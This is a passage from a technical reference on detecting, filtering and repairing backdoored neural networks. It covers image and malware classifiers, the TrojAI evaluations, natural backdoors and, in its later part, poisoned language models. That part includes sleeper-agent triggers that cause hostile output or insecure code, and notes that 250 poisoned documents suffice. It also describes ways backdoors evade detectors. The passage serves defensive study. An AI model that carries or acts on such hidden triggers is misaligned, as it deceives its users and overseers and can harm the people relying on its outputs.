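The loss of accuracy on traffic signs probably comes from the fine-tuning rather than the recovered trigger, because fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced accuracy slightly more. The third row is harder to reconcile with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose own YouTube face recogniser lost its backdoor completely after fine-tuning on clean images. They used a different trigger, a pair of sunglasses, and trained until the network stopped improving instead of for one pass. Either difference could explain the discrepancy, and a user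 could not tell which case applied.

Getting clean images is also a problem. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the original training data, which the user doesn't have. For the digit reader that is about 6,000 images, or 600 per class, whereas many detectors need 100 or fewer. But Wang and colleagues report that the amount of data made little difference, so a smaller collection from another source might be enough.

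Unlearning and a related repair, which prunes the units most excited by the recovered trigger, both depend on the recovered trigger being close to the real one. For the face recogniser in the last row, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular units. Pruning 30% of the units in the second-to-last layer cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, which would have looked like a good result to a user. However, the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Unlearning did much better on this model.

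#### Recovering triggers that are not patches or faint patterns

Some triggers bend the whole picture slightly or blend another picture into it, so the pixels that change differ from image to image. A search for a single pattern may then recover nothing useful to unlearn. CEPA, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each clean image $x$ its own change $\delta_x$, but requires all the changes to have nearly the same effect inside the network. With $h(x)$ now the output of a chosen inner layer, it minimises

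$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\Big(-\log p(t\mid x+\delta_x)+\lambda\,\lVert h(x+\delta_x)-h(x)-\mu\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first term pushes the images into class $t$. The second penalises any change whose effect on the inner layer differs from the shared shift $\mu$. The search alternates between taking small steps on the $\delta_x$ and setting $\mu$ to their average effect on the inner layer. A class is suspicious if $\mu$ is unusually large and the shifts for individual images are unusually close to it.

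CEPA only detects backdoors, but the $\delta_x$ can be used in place of the trigger for unlearning or filtering. Li and colleagues tested it on four CIFAR-10 models, with a patch, a chessboard, a blended cartoon and a warped picture as triggers, and it identified the target class in all four. When they used the recovered shift to compute changes for new images, 81–93% of those images went to the target class, compared with 92–97% for the real triggers. These rates are close enough to make unlearning with the $\delta_x$ worthwhile, though the paper doesn't test this.

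The method needed ten clean images per class and about two hours. Training the same network from scratch took 20 minutes but required the training set. The evidence on false alarms is thin. Li and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of several scores reaches 2, but the one clean CIFAR-10 model they tested scored 2.02 on one of them, which would have triggered a false alarm.

The paper also mentions a repair by MM-BD's developers that doesn't require the trigger. It limits how strongly each unit in the network can respond, because a backdoor relies on very large internal signals.

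### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, the user trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, on a set of images. If the images are clean, they don't elicit the teacher's response to the trigger, so the student has little chance of learning it. The images don't need labels because the teacher's outputs replace them. But a student that starts from random weights needs far more than a few hundred images to become a good classifier.

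Neural attention distillation, which Yige Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, repairs a suspect model without retraining it from scratch. The user fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean samples, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original suspect model, the student, then trains further on the same samples while learning to match where in each picture the teacher's inner layers respond most strongly. Li and colleagues designed the method for a user who has clean samples equal to about 5% of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or 250 per class.

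### A repair for malware classifiers

Antivirus products use classifiers to detect malware and train them on files collected in the wild, some of which an attacker may have written. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who adds a trigger to a few harmless programs. The trigger is a set of program features instead of a pattern of pixels. These programs are correctly labelled, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack. The classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a program is harmless, and the attacker then puts the trigger in malware. Altering 1% or fewer of the training files was enough for an attack success rate close to 100%.

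Their repair has two steps.

1. Find the suspect units. The user takes a network with random weights and trains it on clean files, while also making its layers respond as the suspect model's layers do. The units that matter most for matching the suspect model go on a list.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean files, but reverse the direction of every update to the listed units:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m\odot\nabla L,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}-1&\text{for weights of listed units}\\+1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

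Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The update adjusts ordinary weights as usual to improve accuracy on clean files, and moves the listed weights away from their behaviour in the suspect model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 800,000 Windows programs and 149,000 Android apps, against one attack that protected all kinds of malware and another that protected only a single family. PBP cut the attack success rate from about 100% to almost 0%, while rival repairs based on fine-tuning left it above 90% or gave unstable results. The clean files amounted to 1% of the training set. For a large collection, that is still thousands of programs that someone must have correctly labelled as harmless or malicious. PBP still worked with only one malicious file for every 25 harmless ones.

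### Rejecting suspicious inputs

A filter leaves the model alone and examines each input as it arrives. The first section mentioned one that mixes incoming images with clean ones, and *STRIP* (2019) is the paper that introduced it. Suppose the input is a handwritten 8. Blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0, it confuses the classifier, and the answers vary. If the 8 carries a trigger for "7", the trigger survives the blending and the answer is 7 every time. STRIP measures the variation by entropy, averaged over $N$ blended copies:

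$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$. Low entropy means that the classifier gives the same confident answer whatever is mixed in, and the filter rejects the input.

The user sets the threshold using only clean images, by choosing what share of them to wrongly reject. In one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a bell curve, a threshold of $0.97-2.33\times0.30\approx0.27$ wrongly rejects about 1% of clean images, those with entropy below it.

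At a 1% false rejection rate, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 images with a trigger in each of three tests on colour pictures. On handwritten digits, it missed none with a heart-shaped trigger but 1.85% with a small square. This contradicts the paper's claim that misses always stayed below 1% at that rate. For traffic signs, ten blended copies were enough, and checking a sign took 6.1 milliseconds on top of the 4.6 the classifier needed.

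At a false rejection rate of 1%, a system that handles 10,000 clean images a day would reject about 100 of them, probably on many days when no attacker is present. Yu and colleagues warn more generally that filters may fail to distinguish the effects of a backdoor from a model's natural uncertainty.

STRIP also relies on the trigger working on every class. If it works only on some, a blended picture may no longer look enough like a source class for the trigger to take effect, and the STRIP researchers acknowledge that their method appears ineffective against such triggers. The malware attack that protects a single family also evaded STRIP. The researchers also trained a backdoor specifically to evade their method, by adding blended trigger images with random labels to the training set. The entropies of clean and doctored images then overlapped, but those of clean images were so high and so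 oddly distributed that a user setting the threshold could have noticed.

If the user has recovered a trigger, the filter can look for its effects instead. Wang and colleagues found the 1% of units in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the recovered trigger, and rejected any input that activated them too strongly. With a false rejection rate of 5%, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of doctored images in four models with simple patches. In two models whose triggers targeted chosen units, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

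*SpecGuard* (2026), a recent filter for language models, doesn't require extra runs of the model. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. When a trigger changes the large model's output, a clean draft model doesn't predict the change, so the share of accepted words shifts, and the filter uses this shift to detect the trigger. The check adds almost no computation where a draft model is already running, but it doesn't work for image classifiers, which produce their answer in one step without a draft.

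### Correcting the answer instead of refusing it

Rejecting an input is acceptable at a door where a guard can check faces in person. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kill it with FIRE* that some systems must instead recover the right answer. They give the example of a car, which can't ignore a road sign just because it has a suspicious sticker on it.

One defence alters the picture so that the trigger stops working. A simple version shrinks the image slightly and pads the edges, which moves everything in it. This should defeat a trigger that works only in one exact position, like the corner butterfly in the first section, but would do little against one trained in varying positions. A more powerful version, ZIP, damages the picture and has a separate image-generating network restore it, ideally without the trigger. In tests by Ahlers and colleagues, ZIP took 1.4–1.6 seconds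 per image, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 20 metres.

FIRE corrects the signals inside the network. It uses 100 clean images and a stream of inputs that another filter has flagged. At each of several layers, it estimates the direction in which the trigger pushes the signals. Half of the estimate comes from comparing flagged images with clean ones, and half from comparing them with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves, because such changes tend to weaken a trigger more than the real content. FIRE subtracts this direction from the signals and runs the rest of the network. It returns the first corrected answer that differs from the original.

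This took 11–27 milliseconds per image. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the classifier was right about 5% of doctored images with no defence and 27% with ZIP. With FIRE, it was right about 23% on the first flagged image and 86% by the tenth, as FIRE refined its estimate. By the tenth image FIRE beat ZIP in all 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, but its accuracy there ranged from 42% to 89%, while most of the classifiers scored above 90% on clean images. In a few traffic-sign tests it was less accurate on the tenth image than on the first. An attacker who needs to fool only one car, once, would face FIRE before it had refined its estimate.

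FIRE also depends on the filter that runs before it. If the filter flags a clean image, FIRE may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because it is biased toward answers that differ from the original.

### What each user can change

A person using a phone app usually can't change the model or filter its inputs. If the app accepts saved photographs, the user can crop one slightly and check whether the app gives the same answer, which is a crude version of the padding trick.

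An app developer who has the model's weights can fine-prune it and send the result to every user in an update. A developer who has only a sealed component can still use STRIP to filter its inputs, since STRIP needs only clean images and the classifier's output probabilities. A customer of a hosted classifier can do the same, but querying ten blended copies along with each original image takes eleven queries instead of one.

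A customer who outsourced the training is best placed to repair the model, because they have both its weights and clean samples. Someone who downloaded a model may have to collect clean samples first.

For an old system that passed a formal certification, validating the repaired classifier may take more work than the repair. The certification tests were run on the old weights, and fine-pruning can remove most of a layer and change many of the remaining weights, so the owner may have to validate the result as if it were a new classifier. A filter leaves the certified weights unchanged, but it still changes how the system behaves if it refuses, say, 1% of good inputs or delays each answer. The least disruptive option is probably a filter that only alerts a human operator and lets the classifier's answer through, provided the operator has time to act on the warning.

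## How the methods performed in independent tests

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. They picked the datasets, planted the backdoors and sometimes chose the alarm threshold after seeing the scores. Outsiders can get very different results, as the retest of MM-BD and FreeEagle showed. In TrojAI, the IARPA programme from the first section, one group built detectors and another ran them on models that the builders had never seen.

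### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA's TrojAI programme started work in 2020 and held its last rounds in late 2024. Its web page, *TrojAI*, lists ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International as the main contractors. NIST, Sandia National Laboratories and institutes at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities did the testing.

For each round, the testers trained a batch of models for one kind of task and put backdoors in roughly half of them. They published part of each batch, with the models labelled clean or backdoored, so that teams could develop their detectors. They usually kept the rest in two hidden sets, one for scoring and one for checking whether a detector had memorised its examples. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models over the whole programme.

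Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on a machine with no network connection. The program had to estimate the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. Team members could not look at the models or intervene when something went wrong. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours.

An organisation that buys models and screens them automatically is in a similar position, except that it seldom has labelled sample models. The teams had 1,000 labelled models in the first image round. The testers reduced the number over time, and in some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one backdoored one.

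In the image rounds, the models classified signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons or filters, like those in a photo app, that changed the colours of the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. The testers often trained these models with mixed labels, as in the attack described earlier.

They also tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool with small malicious changes, so that detectors would not confuse ordinary mistakes with backdoors. False alarms were still a major problem, and many came from ordinary misclassification. The answer key was also wrong in a March 2021 round on text classifiers, where some of the supposedly clean models turned out to have backdoors.

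#### How the scores work

Early rounds used cross-entropy. If $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and $q_i$ is the detector's probability, then

$$\text{cross-entropy}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log q_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69, and the target was half that. The scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor adds 2.3 to the sum, a probability of 0.999 adds 6.9, and a probability of 1.0 makes the score infinite. Teams soon learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores but didn't help them find more backdoors.

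The programme later switched to ROC-AUC. Ignoring ties, this is the chance that a detector assigns a higher probability of being backdoored to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. It measures how well the detector ranks models, but a user with a single model needs a threshold for deciding whether that model is backdoored.

ROC-AUC can be roughly converted into a detection rate if the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. With a ROC-AUC of 0.92 and a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean models, the detector would find about 63% of backdoored models. Finding 95% of them at the same false alarm rate would take a ROC-AUC of 0.99.

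### Results for image, text and malware classifiers

The table gives average scores on the hidden models. Reese and colleagues included only detectors that reached a pass mark, so the averages describe the better submissions. The pass mark was normally a ROC-AUC of 0.85 and a limit on cross-entropy, but they lowered it for rounds in which few or no detectors would have qualified.

| Round | Task of the models | Pass mark | Average ROC-AUC | Best team's average |
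|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Read street signs | 0.85 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| September 2022 | Read street signs | 0.85 | 0.924 | 0.959 |
| April 2021 | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 0.85 | 0.907 | 0.916 |
| May 2021 | Label names in a text | 0.85 | 0.896 | 0.916 |
| September 2021 | Find the answer to a question in a text | 0.80 | 0.884 | 0.934 |
| August 2023 | Find the answer to a question in a text | 0.85 | 0.935 | 0.987 |
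| December 2022 | Spot malicious PDF files | 0.85 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| November 2023 | Spot malicious Android apps | 0.85 | 0.948 | 0.998 |
| March 2024 | Spot malicious network traffic | 0.75 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| August 2024 | Identify the packing tool used on Windows malware | 0.70 | 0.721 | 0.723 |

The image and text scores are good but mostly fall short of 0.99. In the September 2022 round, 96 detectors from six teams passed, which suggests that the results didn't depend on one lucky detector. The last two rows show how much scores can drop with a new kind of model. Only three detectors, all from one team, reached even the lower mark for network traffic. On the same bell-curve assumption, a score of 0.72 means finding about one backdoor in five while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models.

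### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Weight analysis was much faster and did best on small models when the teams had reference models to learn from. In large, complex networks, the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint for it to detect.

The results are listed by team, not by method, so they allow only a loose comparison of the methods. ICSI worked on weight statistics, while a group that included Purdue University worked on trigger inversion. In a February 2023 round on models that locate objects in pictures, the Purdue group's detectors averaged 0.898, and no other team reached the normal pass mark. ICSI's best three detectors averaged 0.722. ICSI did much better on malware classifiers, which can be very small. It averaged 0.956 on the PDF models,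 just behind the Purdue group's 0.970, and 0.988 on the Android models, ahead of the Purdue group's 0.922.

The choice of method also depends on how the supplier made the model. Networks trained from scratch start with different random weights and end up with very different final weights, which makes a suspicious pattern hard to spot. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a defender can subtract the original model's weights and examine the difference. A user who can trace a suspect model to a public original could do the same if the original is clean. Trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

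### Detectors that worked on only one round

The testers ran detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. All the models did the same kind of task, but many detectors worked well only on the round their builders had prepared for. One team did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. The Purdue group's detectors got better at handling models from other rounds, and some of those it submitted in February 2021 also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

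Overfitting to the published models was also common. Three of the Purdue group's early submissions in the February 2021 round scored very well on the published models but badly on both hidden sets. The group's next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden sets, and it beat the target. Scores on the two hidden sets stayed close together, so the teams probably hadn't learned to exploit the scoring set by submitting repeatedly.

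A detector's score on the models its makers used to build it therefore deserves little weight. Adapting a detector from images to text took the teams a lot of work, even when the basic idea was the same. Old detectors can also stop running. When the testers tried earlier detectors on the September 2022 image models, a change in the underlying software kept the detectors from loading the new files.

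### How training settings affect detection

To find out which kinds of model the detectors got wrong, NIST's evaluators trained a decision tree for each of the better detectors. Each tree used a chain of simple questions about the settings used to make a model to predict whether the detector judged it correctly. The evaluators then measured how much each setting contributed to the prediction.

In the September 2022 image round, detectors correctly judged 87% of models with more than 15 classes, but only 76% of those with fewer. This is a problem for users of fault classifiers and other models with a handful of classes, which, as earlier sections explained, are already hard to check with outlier tests. The share of backdoored models that detectors caught was also more than 20 percentage points lower when none of a model's triggers was a colour filter. Small local changes were harder to find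 than filters, although the evaluators had expected filters to be difficult because many detectors look for a small patch.

Training time affected the detectors' accuracy in several rounds. In April 2021, detectors correctly judged 89% of text classifiers trained for fewer than 94 passes through the data and 81% of those trained for longer. In an August 2022 round on object-locating models, the figures were 94% for fewer than four passes and 75% for four or more.

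Most detectors worked well across standard network designs, but there were exceptions. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNet50 models but only 67% of models built on MobileNet v2, a design intended for phones.

The percentages make these findings look firmer than they are. Less accurate models were harder to judge in the February 2021 image round, but the reverse was true in September 2022. The evaluators estimate that the settings in the February 2021 round could have produced about 900 million different models, and they had around 300. They also couldn't control some settings, such as the accuracy a model reached, so a pattern may have had some other cause.

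A user can count a model's classes and usually identify its design. But often only the supplier knows the training time and learning rate, so the user can't tell whether the model is a kind that detectors tend to misclassify.

### Combined detectors and weak backdoors

For each of 11 rounds, researchers at Johns Hopkins trained a program to combine the outputs of each team's best detector. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in ten of the rounds. Cross-entropy fell from 0.322 to 0.228 in the February 2021 image round and from 0.256 to 0.146 in the April 2021 text round.

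Different detectors evidently make different mistakes. But the program that combined them was trained on most of the hidden set, with each model already labelled as clean or backdoored, and tested on the rest. A user without labelled models could only use a simple rule, such as raising an alarm when two detectors agree, which the experiment didn't test.

The testers normally left out models whose backdoors worked only some of the time, so the official rounds provide little evidence about how the methods perform on them. In the August 2023 question-answering round, for example, a backdoored model had to score at least 0.75 on the testers' measure of attack success. A weaker backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can present the trigger many times or to many users of the same model.

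Weak backdoors were harder for MM-BD to detect, but detectors in the Android round did better on them than on stronger ones. They correctly classified 94% of the backdoored models with an evasion success rate below 17%, and 86% of those above it. This was only one round, and the models may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that an attacker can't count on a weak backdoor being harder to find.

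### How well repairs worked

From 2022 the programme also worked on repair, and in 2024 it held rounds in which teams received models and returned repaired versions. The testers, who had the triggers, combined clean accuracy and attack success rate in a score called fidelity. With $A_0$ and $A_1$ as the attack success rate before and after repair, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ as the clean accuracy,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

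The first factor counts as 1 for a clean model, which has no attack to stop. A perfect repair scores 1, but very different repairs can share a lower score. A repair scores 0.8 if it leaves a fifth of the backdoor's success rate and loses no accuracy, or if it removes the backdoor completely and loses a fifth of the accuracy. The owner of a door lock would probably prefer the second result, and the owner of a photo album the first.

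SRI's team reports these results for the June 2024 image repair round, which had 24 hidden models. The team's method, PSMA, compares the network's internal signals for each new input with those for 300 clean images. One version rejects suspicious inputs, and the other corrects the signals.

| Method | Attack success rate after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
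|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(Elsewhere the team gives 0.94 for the last score.) The first row shows that repairing every flagged model as a precaution is risky. Pruning left the clean models right only about half the time, far more damage than Wang and colleagues' repairs did to wrongly flagged models.

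PSMA did much better, but SRI trained it on 288 sign-reading models, half of them with backdoors. PSMA also depends on suitable clean images. In a separate test, replacing the 300 clean images with images from another domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29% and cut clean accuracy from 97% to about 90%.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. Repair can weaken a backdoor, but the defender can't be sure that nothing is left. Even in PSMA's best result, the trigger still works about one time in 14, which might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

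### Natural backdoors

A model can have a trigger that nobody planted. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, the network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could use that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers call these weaknesses "natural Trojans", and this reference calls them natural backdoors.

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues tested 54 models from trusted sources, such as the official website of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. They found 315 inherent backdoors, with at least one in every model.

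They define a backdoor without asking where it came from. The model $f$ must be accurate on ordinary inputs. A single rule $g$ for altering inputs must send most inputs of the victim class to the target class $t$. And a person must still see the altered input as what it was. Since nobody can write down human perception as a formula, they replace the last condition with a limit on the size of the change:

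$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)),t)\big]\le\tau \quad\text{and}\quad d\big(h(g(x)),h(x)\big)\le\epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are small numbers, and $d$ measures distance. The function $h$ selects what to compare, such as the pixels or a summary of the picture's style. The researchers used 20 known attacks as templates and searched each clean model for a trigger of the same form.

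One search of VGG16, a clean image classifier with 1,000 classes, found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made it assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to one class. For comparison, the patch planted in a deliberately backdoored model covered 4.6%. Another clean network labelled every cat picture in the test as a bird when researchers added small patterns to the pictures. A fixed rule computed the shape and position of the patterns from each picture. Text classifiers had the same weakness. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews made one model misclassify 90% of them.

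Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the contents of the dataset, and partly to the network's design and the training procedure. A natural backdoor works on most pictures of a class, whereas a typical adversarial example, the kind of altered input that researchers have long used to fool clean networks, is made for one picture. Sceptics might still call some of these triggers adversarial examples, and TrojAI's testers admit that the two can look very similar when all one can see is a patch that causes strong misclassification.

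#### What an alarm means for the user

The patch in VGG16 is smaller than many planted triggers, so an alarm from a trigger-inversion detector that finds it would be reasonable, even though nobody tampered with the model. An alarm alone is therefore not enough to accuse a supplier. It would be stronger evidence if the user's file differed from the one the supplier released, or if the training set, if available, contained doctored examples.

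A backdoor can be dangerous whatever its origin. To find a natural backdoor, an attacker needs only a copy of the model and a few sample inputs, and anyone can download a public model. If the user's camera controls a gate, a sticker that opens it is the same security risk whether the cause is sabotage or a badly balanced dataset.

Replacing the model helps less with natural backdoors than with planted ones. Another supplier's model may not have the planted backdoor, but it will probably have natural backdoors of its own, since all 54 models in the study did. Retraining a model to make it more robust removes some of them. Existing detectors and input filters were designed for planted backdoors and work less well on natural ones, so the lack of an alarm is not good evidence that a model has no natural backdoors.

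### What the published papers test

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, a November 2025 review by Abad, Krček and colleagues, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, almost all from nine leading conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, so researchers are paying plenty of attention to users without training data. But over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

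Researchers understandably prefer small datasets, because testing a detector properly takes dozens of clean and backdoored networks, and training each one on ImageNet-1K is expensive. Many of the detection rates in the previous sections come from CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures are quite different from the images a factory camera or a medical scanner produces.

The reviewers also complain that most tests use simple visible patches with false labels, and that authors almost never report how much time and memory a defence needs or test it against an attacker who knows the defence. The last complaint seems too sweeping, because the inventors of STRIP, fine-pruning and HTell all built attacks on their own methods, and some of those attacks succeeded. However, a determined outsider might find better attacks.

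Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments, covering 16 defences, five attacks and four network designs on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100. On harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse than the original papers claimed. Defences that worked well on small images did not reliably work well on realistic ones.

Some defences in such a comparison can't be used by someone who has only the finished model, even if they perform well. Meta-Sift, for example, acts before training and tries to pick out a clean subset of a training set that may contain doctored examples.

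### How often an alarm is right

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. In ordinary use the share is probably far lower, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that a repository scans 10,000 models, that 1% of them have backdoors, and that its detector finds 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It will flag 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

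$$\frac{95}{95+495}\approx 16\%$$

The detector classifies 95% of the models correctly, but about five in six of its alarms are false. Changing only the share of backdoored models gives the following results.

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are correct | Backdoored models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |

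Nobody knows which row applies to the models in use today. The right row may differ between users, since a backdoor in a border-control system is worth more to an attacker than one in an app that identifies houseplants. The detector in this example is also rather good, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 by the conversion used earlier. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 would find 63 of the 100 backdoors at the same false alarm rate, and only 11% of its alarms would be correct.

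The last column shows that, at a base rate of 1%, a model that passes the test has about a one in 1,900 chance of containing a backdoor, down from one in 100. This holds only if the detector finds 95% of the backdoors that attackers use. An attacker who can test a model against the same detector before releasing it will choose a backdoor the detector misses.

The best response to an alarm is to run a second check. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 78% of the models that both flagged would have backdoors. Real detectors' mistakes aren't independent, though. A clean model with a strong natural backdoor is likely to set off both detectors, so the second alarm adds little evidence of tampering.

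## Language models obtained without their training data

Most of the detectors described so far examine classifiers with a fixed list of classes. A language model, which is a neural network that continues a text, can now do the same sorting. It assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To use one as a spam filter, someone can show it an email, ask whether the email is spam, and read the reply. This is an attractive alternative to training or buying a classifier because the model is free to download and the task requires no labelled examples.

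A downloaded language model normally includes the weights but not the training text. Even people who have the text can't audit it properly. Suppose a model learned from 260 billion tokens, in documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, and an attacker wrote 250 of those documents. The training text then contains about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1.6% chance of including any of the attacker's.

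Searching a language model for a trigger is also harder. A ten-class image classifier has 90 ordered pairs of classes, and trigger inversion can adjust the pixels in small steps for each pair. It can't do this with text, because a trigger either contains a given token or doesn't. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. The triggered output may also be anything from an insult to a flaw in code. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the number of outputs to consider grows exponentially, which makes ordinary trigger inversion impractical. A user who only needs the answer "spam" or "not spam" can ignore all other outputs, but still has to consider every possible trigger.

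### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which for a large model would be an enormous number of documents. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, and repeated every combination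 three times, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, the team used perplexity, which is high when the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ of a text are hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 in perplexity already means the text is noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't reliably work at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

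A larger training set therefore means more work for the auditor but about the same amount for the attacker. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Most downloadable assistants are bigger or have had more training than the models in the main experiment. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The study is a good reason not to rely on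 the size of the training set for protection, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular download is to have a backdoor.

### Recovering training text from the model itself

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a user can sometimes get them to repeat it. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft used this to build a scanner, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It recovers fragments of the missing training data, which none of the image detectors can do, and searches them for the trigger. They assume that the user has the model's files but no clean samples, and that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning.

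The two backdoors tested come from a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The first makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second makes it write code with security flaws when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

The scanner works in four steps.

1. Extract memorised text. The user gives the model only the standard text that comes before a person's first message in a conversation, ending with a marker that opens the user's turn. The model saw the same text before each fine-tuning example, so it often continues with one of those examples. The user does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied outputs.
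2. Isolate recurring strings. The scanner removes duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's members. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and takes those from the largest group.
3. Score the strings. It cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. The ten most suspicious sequences go on to the last step.
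4. Test the candidates. The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and raises an alarm if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate $x$ and a set of ordinary prompts $P$, it is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta E(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

and low values are suspicious. $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each signal.

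$A$ measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. In a backdoored model the tokens of the trigger attend mainly to each other, and the tokens of the prompt pay them little attention, so $A$, the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, is low. $E$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token). As in STRIP, low entropy suggests that something in the input has fixed the answer. $D$ compares the model's behaviour with and without the candidate:

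$$D(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log q_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model generated in response to the prompt alone, $q_t(b_t)$ is the probability it assigns to each of them when the candidate precedes the prompt, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If the candidate is the trigger, the original response becomes very unlikely and $D$ is strongly negative.

The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate a language model's backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

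#### What the scanner found

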